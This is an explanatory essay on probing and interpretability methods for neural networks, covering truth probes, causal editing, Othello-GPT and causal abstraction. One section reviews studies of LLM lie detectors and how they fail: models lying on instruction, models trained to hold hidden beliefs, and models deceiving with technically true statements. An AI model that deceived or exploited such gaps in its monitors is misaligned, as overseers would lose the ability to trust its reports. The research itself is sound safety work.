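One way to avoid depending on human labels is to look for a structure that only knowledge should have. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes a contrast pair, one version ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and the other in "No" ($x^-$). After subtracting the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, it trains a probe $p$ to minimize

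$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

added up over all the questions. The loss is low when the two readings sum to 1 and one of them is close to 0. The idea is that exactly one of the two answers is true, and that few other things inside a language model would follow this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version has zero loss, because the two readings always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0. The same construction works for any other yes-or-no property.

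The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. Two standard methods for finding the main groupings in data predicted the random word instead, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy. The contrast-consistent probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

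The next experiment replaced the random word with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly remained accurate.

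Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be knowledge. They also caution that in their own results, a probe that appears to track Alice's opinion may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in that opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found a similar result with plain statements and their negations. Their contrast-consistent probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, so the probes had mostly learned to detect "not".

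How prominent a feature is depends on the prompts as much as on the model, so a researcher can change it without meaning to. An ordinary linear probe trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so these failures do not show that the activations lacked the right information. Labels help select a feature, but they can't separate two features that fit them equally well.

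### The case for a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) accepted that earlier probes had failed and asked whether better data would help. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their opposites, and trained linear probes on three LLaMA-2 models.

True statements are usually more predictable, so a probe that seems to track truth might be tracking probability instead. For the Spanish statements without "not", truth and the probability that the largest model assigned to the text had a correlation of 0.95. With "not", the correlation was −0.89, because the most likely word to follow "does not mean" is often the correct translation, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, using passages that made no factual claims. These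 probes separated true statements from false ones well where truth and probability agree, but did worse than chance on some statements where they conflict. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish vocabulary. These two kinds of statements share no obvious superficial property. However, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

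Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained without negations fail on them. They describe the activation for a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of that kind, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 without a negation and −1 with one. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The direction $t_P$ also separates them, but it reverses when a negation is present.

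The product $\tau p$ is +1 both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", so it is the matching column of the table above. Without negations $p$ is always 1, and true and false statements differ along $t_G + t_P$. No amount of such data can separate the two directions. With negations, true and false statements differ along $t_G - t_P$ instead. How well a probe that learned $t_G + t_P$ will do on them depends on

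$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe gets no signal. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe's readings tend to be backwards. This would explain accuracies of around 40%, although Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model and nonlinear probes.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from $t_G$, with a threshold that allows for negation, and compared it with other methods on LLaMA3-8B:

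| Test | Classifier using $t_G$ | Ordinary linear probe | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on a new topic | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| The model's own lies and honest replies | 95% | 79% | 73% |

The last row comes from role-playing scenarios, such as one in which the model is an estate agent selling a house with termites. The classifier was trained only on simple factual statements, so 95% is impressive, though it rests on only 104 clear-cut replies. In another test, Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations for the city statements, and a linear probe could still separate true from false. Some truth-related information was evidently specific to that topic, and a probe trained only on cities might have relied on it.

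In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one possible reason why a language model would develop a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so recognizing a falsehood helped to predict what came next. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this account. But the same pressure could also produce a direction for whether a passage is reliable, which is not quite the same as whether a statement is true.

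### Role-play and obedience

The toughest recent test of these probes is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Lennart Bürger co-authored. Three language models answered factual questions while playing characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The final dataset had 8,916 responses, all to questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, and those ordinary answers defined what counted as true.

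At first, many of the earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones quite well. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by reading the prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with one suspected correlate:

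- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt gives the character a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one follows the instruction, "[11]".

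The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher truth reading than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false answer gets a higher reading than every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
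| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four probes, which came from or closely followed earlier work, all scored below chance on the compliance test. They tended to give the obedient answer the higher truth reading, even when it was wrong. A model that lies on instruction is also being obedient, so these probes could give its lies a high truth reading.

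The new probe in the last row was trained partly on questions for which the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so the false answer was both the obedient and the likely one. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are expected, because von Klinski and colleagues chose the training data to remove those correlates. Its score of 0.98 on characters is better evidence, because the probe had not trained on any characters.

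There are probably other correlates nobody has identified. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Something other than likelihood, the character's belief, or compliance must have caused the low score.

A probe that scores low on the character tests might still be tracking what the character takes to be true, which is worth knowing for some purposes. But it would be a mistake to report the result as what the ordinary assistant takes to be true.

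Other work from 2026 also found that a probe that detects one kind of lie may not detect another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that activation probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Truth also differs from honesty, because a statement can mislead without being false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models reliably deceive with such statements, which even a perfect truth probe would not flag.

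### Ruling out correlates

These experiments use three main remedies, and each excludes a different range of correlates.

Both members of a contrast pair share everything except the answer, so topic, length and style can't explain a difference in their readings. But a pair does not control for anything that changes along with the answer. The probe trained on honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt was one of the most stable when the character prompt stayed fixed, yet it had the worst compliance score in the table. In its training data, the honest answer repeated information from the prompt and the dishonest one contradicted it, so agreement with the prompt always accompanied honesty.

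Decorrelated data deals with a correlate that the researcher can name. Marks and Tegmark suggest a simple probe whose direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Under the linear representation hypothesis, with one direction $\theta_t$ for truth and another $\theta_c$ for a correlate,

$$\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} = \Delta_t\,\theta_t + \Delta_c\,\theta_c,$$

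where $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_c$ are the differences in average strength between true and false statements. If the correlate is equally common in both groups, $\Delta_c$ is zero and its direction drops out. The usual way of training a linear probe doesn't guarantee this. Even with balanced data, it may tilt the probe away from $\theta_t$ to reduce interference from an overlapping direction. And nobody can balance a dataset for a correlate that they haven't thought of.

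Testing a probe on a new domain can reveal that it tracks a correlate nobody has named. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most excited a single neuron in BERT seemed to share a clear theme, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. They traced the illusion partly to common text datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English, and recommended using several. Good transfer still doesn't rule out correlates that hold in both domains. For example, a probe that tracked whether statements are commonly believed would transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary just as well as one that tracked whether they are true.

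Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the probe may have tracked a correlate that was absent from the new data, or the network may encode the same feature in a way that one linear probe can't read everywhere. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes the second problem common. They test this by withholding combinations of features from training.

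In an invented example, a layer of two neurons stores three features. A horse adds (1, 0) to the activation, a saddle adds (0, 1) and snow adds (−1, −1). The training photographs show either a horse with a saddle or a saddle in the snow:

| Photograph | Activation $(a, b)$ | Probe A: $2a + b - 0.5$ | Probe B: $2a - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and saddle (training) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Saddle and snow (training) | (−1, 0) | −2.5 | −2 |
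| Horse and snow (withheld) | (0, −1) | −1.5 | 1 |

A positive number means "horse". Both probes classify all the training data correctly, but Probe A misses the horse in the snow because it relies partly on the saddle. Nothing in the training data favours Probe B. If there are more features and their strengths vary, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination.

Sparse coding avoids this by searching, separately for each activation, for a small number of known directions that add up to it. For (0, −1), this gives a horse and snow. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with up to 500 underlying features. On withheld combinations, linear probes got 83% right. Sparse coding got 92% when it learned the directions from the data and about 97% when it was given the true ones. With thousands of features, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions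 well and did worse than the linear probes, though it still reached about 97% with the true directions. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes at any size, mainly because many of their learned directions were wrong.

Theory suggests the difference could be large in real models. Ignoring constant factors, if a hundred of a million features are present at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions.

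There is much less evidence from real language models. Across eight text-classification tasks on the model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. These tests used only familiar combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have therefore shown how a probe can fail on new combinations, but not how often truth probes fail for this reason.

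### What would make it a belief?

If a reading passes all these tests, we can then ask whether the state behind it is belief-like. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for this, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and inaccurate beliefs would not do that. The condition applies only to these matters, just as someone interpreting a stranger's language would start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

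**Coherence** requires that a statement and its negation get opposite readings, that rephrasing a statement not change its reading, and that the method also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". The classifier that scored 94% on new topics and 75% on joined statements only partly meets this condition.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a network stored truth along one direction but reversed it for some topics, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods. Marks and Tegmark found a case like this in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, where true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both.

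**Use** requires the model to draw on the state when it decides what to output.

None of these conditions is enough alone. The probes that failed on negations had been accurate on the original data, and contrast-consistent search relies on a form of coherence that any yes-or-no property can satisfy. Even accuracy, coherence and uniformity together may not single out the model's own beliefs, because the beliefs of a well-informed, consistent person would also meet all three. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to track the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what those people will write.

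An analogy from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper shows why it matters whether a network uses the information a probe reads. Someone forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs. He buys stocks based on his own mistaken predictions. A probe could likewise turn something in a network's activations into correct answers that the network itself doesn't use.

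## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A network can carry information that it doesn't use. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier fires exactly when a photograph contains a horse, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe could detect horses perfectly from this neuron, and no test would show that it was detecting a correlate instead. Yet a researcher could set the neuron to any value without changing the network's output.

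Real cases are rarely this clear, because almost every neuron has some effect on later layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims to sort out what different experiments can show. The lowest rung covers correlations, the next covers the effects of changing something, and the top covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. To show that the layer influences refusal, a researcher has to change its activations and see whether the chatbot refuses more or less often.

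### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have had much the same argument. In a typical experiment, people look at gratings tilted in one of two directions while a scanner measures activity in many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers then train a linear classifier to tell from the pattern across voxels which grating a person saw. They usually assume that if they can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

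Its defenders accept that a powerful nonlinear classifier might extract information that the brain could never use. But a linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs, much as a single neuron might, so they take its success to show that the information is in a form the brain can use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they use anything that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain does.

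For example, most cells in the visual area V5 encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. A later study found a bias in how V1 responds to different directions. This bias appears to explain the result, and it has little to do with how V1 encodes motion. Low accuracy can also mislead. Researchers could not decode face identity from scans of certain face-sensitive areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings showed that these areas represent it strongly.

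Some of these problems come from the scanner, because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons. A probe on an artificial network avoids those problems because it reads the exact activations, but it can just as readily use any information that predicts the labels. It can also succeed when the network encodes something differently from the researcher's labels. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because one can be systematically converted into the other, even though the two schemes are different.

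Linking decoding to behaviour gives some evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. In one experiment, researchers decoded shape category from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, while people tried to tell shapes apart. Decoding from the later area worked only on trials that people got right, which suggests that their answers depended on the information there. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that a region's activity can correlate with the information that drives behaviour without itself driving behaviour. They put more hope in psychological models that predict behaviour from the arrangement of activity patterns. For example, two studies found that people categorized objects faster when the brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary.

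Researchers who study artificial networks have a more direct option, since they can change any activation and run the rest of the network again.

### Features the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary examples. They then trained probes on both networks to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. They ran similar experiments on whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

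The results for one type of network were as follows. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary training data | Feature constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes could not have succeeded by memorizing words, because the key words in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. Much of the information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant made little difference.

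They also built an artificial task using strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, in which one string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with smaller activations, so networks may retain irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

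These experiments show that a network can encode a feature its training gave it no reason to use. They leave open whether the networks trained on ordinary sentences used tense, since a feature's usefulness can depend on the dataset. Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, for example, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) probe language models for their next move in a grid world, but treat the scores only as a measure of how well the move can be decoded.

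Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for information that ordinary language models carry but don't use. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a network component's output from its input. They traced which latents contributed to a probe's score for a concept, such as toxicity, and which contributed to the model's next word. The two sets of latents can differ when, for example, a report quotes an abusive message and the model goes on to write that a platform "removed" it.

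In the model Gemma-2-2B, removing the latents that contributed only to the toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the latents that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the latents that contributed only to the probe lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the next word in 25% of cases.

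Some of this separation is unsurprising, because Palit and colleagues had excluded from the first group every latent they traced to the next word. Removing the latents that contributed to both the toxicity probe and the next word changed the word in 38% of cases. The experiment shows that much of what the probe read did not affect the next word, but the model could still have used that information for later words.

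### Erasing a feature

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues published a method called amnesic probing, which erases a feature from a network's activations and measures how much worse the network performs. The researcher first trains a linear probe for the feature, such as part of speech, and removes each activation's component along the probe's direction. A new probe can usually still detect the feature in what remains, so the researcher repeats both steps until linear probes do no better than guessing. The network then completes its computation from the edited activations.

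Removing many directions is likely to harm a network whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

They applied the method to BERT, which predicts hidden words in a sentence. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to a feature's importance. Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Erasing parts of speech made BERT's predictions much worse, but erasing phrase boundaries had almost no effect.

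Harding identifies two weaknesses in this kind of erasure. Nonlinear probes can still recover the feature afterwards, so the network's later layers, which are also nonlinear, might recover it too. A feature that the network uses could then appear unused. The erasure can also disturb other features whose directions overlap with the erased ones, which could make the network appear to use a feature that it doesn't.

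### Harding's ablation test

Harding's test for use is meant to avoid both weaknesses. It calls for an edit that makes an activation less informative about one feature, no matter how later layers read it, without disturbing other features.

A network has no labelled component that reads the activation and outputs "horse", so Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways the later layers might read it. A plausible decoder is a successful probe that also fits what is known about those layers, such as whether they are linear.

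Let $h$ be the activation and $a(h)$ the edited version. The edit has to meet two conditions:

- **Less information about the feature.** Every plausible decoder $g$ for the feature must become less certain: $H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$.
- **No change to other features.** Every plausible decoder $g_Y$ for any other feature $Y$ must give nearly the same reading as before: $D_{KL}(g_Y(h) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h))) \approx 0$, where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

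If the output gets worse after such an edit, the network was using the information on that input.

The two-neuron horse probe from earlier gave the photograph of a horse, with activation (2, 1), a reading of 0.82. Call this decoder A. Suppose there is another plausible horse decoder, B, which computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4h_1 - 6)$ from the first neuron, and a grass decoder, which computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(h_2)$ from the second. The table compares three possible edits:

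| Edit | New activation | Horse, decoder A | Horse, decoder B | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Erase A's direction | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Lower the first neuron until A reads 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Lower the first neuron a little | (1.4, 1) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Erasing A's direction changes the grass reading and makes B predict with near certainty that there is no horse. Lowering the first neuron to 1 doesn't change the grass reading, but it reverses B's answer and leaves its confidence the same. Lowering the neuron to 1.4 reduces the confidence of both horse decoders without affecting the grass decoder, so this edit meets both conditions. The researcher would then run the rest of the network from the edited activations, (1.4, 1), and check whether it does worse at classifying the photograph.

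With three decoders and two neurons, this is easy. In a real network, each part of the test is hard to carry out.

Nobody knows the full set of plausible decoders, and Harding considers specifying it an open problem. If a researcher overlooks one, later layers may still read the feature that way after the edit, and the network will seem not to use the feature. Researchers can reduce this risk by training several probes and checking the edit against all of them. They can also train a probe with random neurons switched off, which encourages it to find every place where the activation encodes the feature.

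Researchers also cannot check every other feature an edit might disturb. Harding gives the example of BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". Suppose an edit removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT then gives "waves" and "wave" about equal probability. BERT may have been using that information. But the edit may also have damaged information about the sentence's structure, so that the activation no longer indicated which noun was the subject. Since probes take little compute to train, researchers can check many other features. They can also look for the smallest edit that works and compare its effects with those of random edits of the same size.

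These precautions are of limited help when two features are closely correlated. If no edit can reduce an activation's information about horses without also reducing its information about saddles, the test can't show which of the two features the network uses. Harding accepts that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which feature the activation represents.

Finally, the output is an imperfect measure of use. Later layers may compensate for the missing information, or the edit may produce an activation unlike any the network normally computes, which could cause errors unrelated to horses. Harding suggests checking the network's provisional prediction after each later layer instead of only its final output. The test also counts only uses that help, so it would miss a network's reliance on a misleading feature, because removing that feature would improve the output.

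Harding presents the two conditions as ideals that experiments approximate, so evidence of use comes in degrees.

### The board inside an Othello network

Othello-GPT, the network described earlier that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, is the best-known case in which researchers moved from probing to editing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to explain why editing matters. The network learned to predict legal moves without receiving the rules or a picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them. Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

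The probes might have computed the board position themselves. If the activations recorded only the moves, such as F5, D6, C3, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its training examples and reconstruct the position. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the possibility that the network represents the board, but the probe reads it from something else in the activations that the network does not use.

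They explain the remedy with a simplified example. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. A researcher changes the number from 1 to −1 and lets the network continue. If the network now predicts the moves that would be legal with a white disc on that square, its predictions depend on the number as expected if the number represented the disc.

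Li and colleagues found this kind of effect when they edited Othello-GPT's activations. The predicted moves shifted towards those that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could produce that board. A stored list of moves therefore can't explain the result.

Later researchers showed that simple linear edits work too, if they change discs between "mine" and "yours" instead of between black and white. The same labels had made linear probes far more accurate. Both results suggest that the network represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

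It is less clear how coherent this model of the board is. In 2024, researchers reported that the network seems to work out the contents of squares by combining many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of applying one general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks treat move sequences that lead to the same position as equivalent. A network trained on randomly generated games did this well, but one trained on championship games often failed, even though nearly all its predicted moves were legal.

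These findings are compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can use its record of the board to choose moves even if it builds that record from a patchwork of rules. Although edits succeeded in the tested positions, the record may be inaccurate in positions unlike them, or the network may use it differently there.

### Edits that mislead

An edit can also change the output exactly as a researcher predicted and still give the wrong idea of how the network normally works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this can happen in subspace patching, where a researcher copies the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction from one run of the network into another.

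A network of this kind needs only three neurons. Let $x$ be 1 if a photograph contains a horse and −1 if it does not. The layer's activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. In normal operation, the second neuron is always 0, so the output is just the third neuron's value, $x$. The first neuron also encodes whether the photograph contains a horse, but the output does not depend on it.

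Now suppose a researcher suspects that the network reads horses along the direction (1, 1, 0). To test this, the researcher takes a photograph without a horse and copies in the component along this direction from a photograph with one:

| Activation | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph without a horse | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Photograph with a horse | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Without a horse, after the edit | (0, 1, −1) | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |

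The output changes from "no horse" to "horse", as the researcher predicted. But the third neuron, which alone determines the output in normal operation, still has the value for "no horse". The edit succeeds because the chosen direction combines an idle neuron with a silent one. The idle neuron differs between the two photographs, so copying the value along this direction also changes the silent neuron, which strongly affects the output once active. Copying the value of either neuron alone would not change the output.

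Makelov and colleagues reported such effects in real language models and called them an interpretability illusion. They suggested removing the part of the chosen direction that has no effect on later layers. If the edit then stops working, they would count the original success as illusory.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition is too broad because even an intuitive and desirable explanation can count as an illusion. The proposed check may therefore reject good explanations. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions reported in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits.

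In the three-neuron example, the edit clearly misleads because we can see the whole network and the second neuron is never active on a real photograph. In a large network, information is usually spread over many directions that affect later layers to different degrees, and it is much harder to say which of them are part of the network's normal operation. The disagreement is mainly about those cases. Neither side denies that an edit can change behaviour by an unusual route, so a change in behaviour in the predicted direction does not by itself show what the network normally uses.

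### Can almost any network run any algorithm?

The edits so far have concerned one feature at a time, and causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" if only one pair matches. For example, the answer is "yes" for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, but "no" for two diamonds beside a smiling face and a frowning one.

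An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on the diamonds with the smiling and frowning faces, then replaces the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the second pair's result with the corresponding part from a run with two smiling faces. In the algorithm, changing this result from "different" to "same" changes the answer from "no" to "yes". If the network's answer changes too, and its answers keep matching the algorithm's after similar swaps for many other inputs and steps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

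Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work that found no suitable groups of individual neurons in a network trained on this task. The algorithm did fit when the researchers rotated the activation space so that they could swap directions instead of neurons. The result depends on which mappings between the network and the algorithm a researcher allows.

This choice matters because, as Sutter and colleagues proved under weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mappings are unrestricted. Roughly, the network must give the right outputs and be large enough for the algorithm, and its layers must lose almost no information. In one of their experiments, very flexible mappings achieved a perfect match on a language task even for models with random weights, which could not do the task.

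Geiger and colleagues compare this with an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others answered that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Sutter and colleagues' result is a stronger challenge because their mappings meet such causal requirements.

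A permissive mapping can find a step that seems to be missing from a circuit. Suppose a small circuit checks whether the first pair of pictures matches, but computes the final answer directly from all four. None of its parts holds the result for the second pair, though anyone who knows the first pair's result and the final answer can work it out. If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", for instance, the second pair must match too. Under a mapping that allows such combinations, the circuit counts as running the three-step algorithm. But some edits then become very artificial. To change the first pair's result as the algorithm requires, a researcher has to rewire the part of the circuit that computes the answer.

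Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit runs the algorithm in a minimal sense. The mapping lets a researcher control the circuit, because each edit has the effect that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Researchers usually also want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a mapping contrived to fit the known cases may not help them predict this.

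If a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we think the child is using the three-step algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, provided the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child fails, we should conclude that the step we identified was at most a check for matching faces, not for sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that the same approach works for language models. In one study, researchers located the steps of an algorithm using only linear mappings, and this helped them predict how the models would behave on new variants of a task. If the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, a variant might give the price in a different currency.

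Under this defence, a causal match is still easy to obtain if researchers may choose any mapping. The defence includes no advance rule for which mappings are acceptable, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between kinds of systems and tasks. But it does provide a test that a contrived mapping is likely to fail. A researcher who finds a horse direction using daylight photographs can keep that direction fixed and edit activations for drawings and night photographs. If the edits stop having the predicted effect, the direction controls the network's answers to daylight photographs but may not be how the network recognizes horses.

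## What has gone wrong when an activation fires without the feature?

The photograph of a cow at night gave the horse probe a reading of 0.73, well above the threshold of 0.5, although there is no horse in it. At least four explanations fit this misfire:

- The network has mistaken the cow for a horse, and the probe has read the network's state correctly. This is misrepresentation.
- The network's state is correct, and the probe has misread it. This is mismeasurement.
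- The direction stands for something broader, such as "horse or horse-like shape". The firing is correct, but the researcher has given the direction the wrong label.
- The direction indicates by degrees how horse-like a photograph is, and the researcher has put the threshold in the wrong place.

Only misrepresentation is a fault in the network. In the other cases, the researcher needs a better probe, label or threshold.

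If the network has mistaken the cow for a horse, the mistake should affect what it does next. An image classifier would label the picture "horse", and a network that removes noise from pictures might add a mane. Probes trained on different photographs should also detect a horse.

Mismeasurement is more likely if the network answers "cow" and retraining the probe on other data removes the misfire. Perhaps most of the horses in the original training set stood in the dark, so the probe came to rely partly on darkness.

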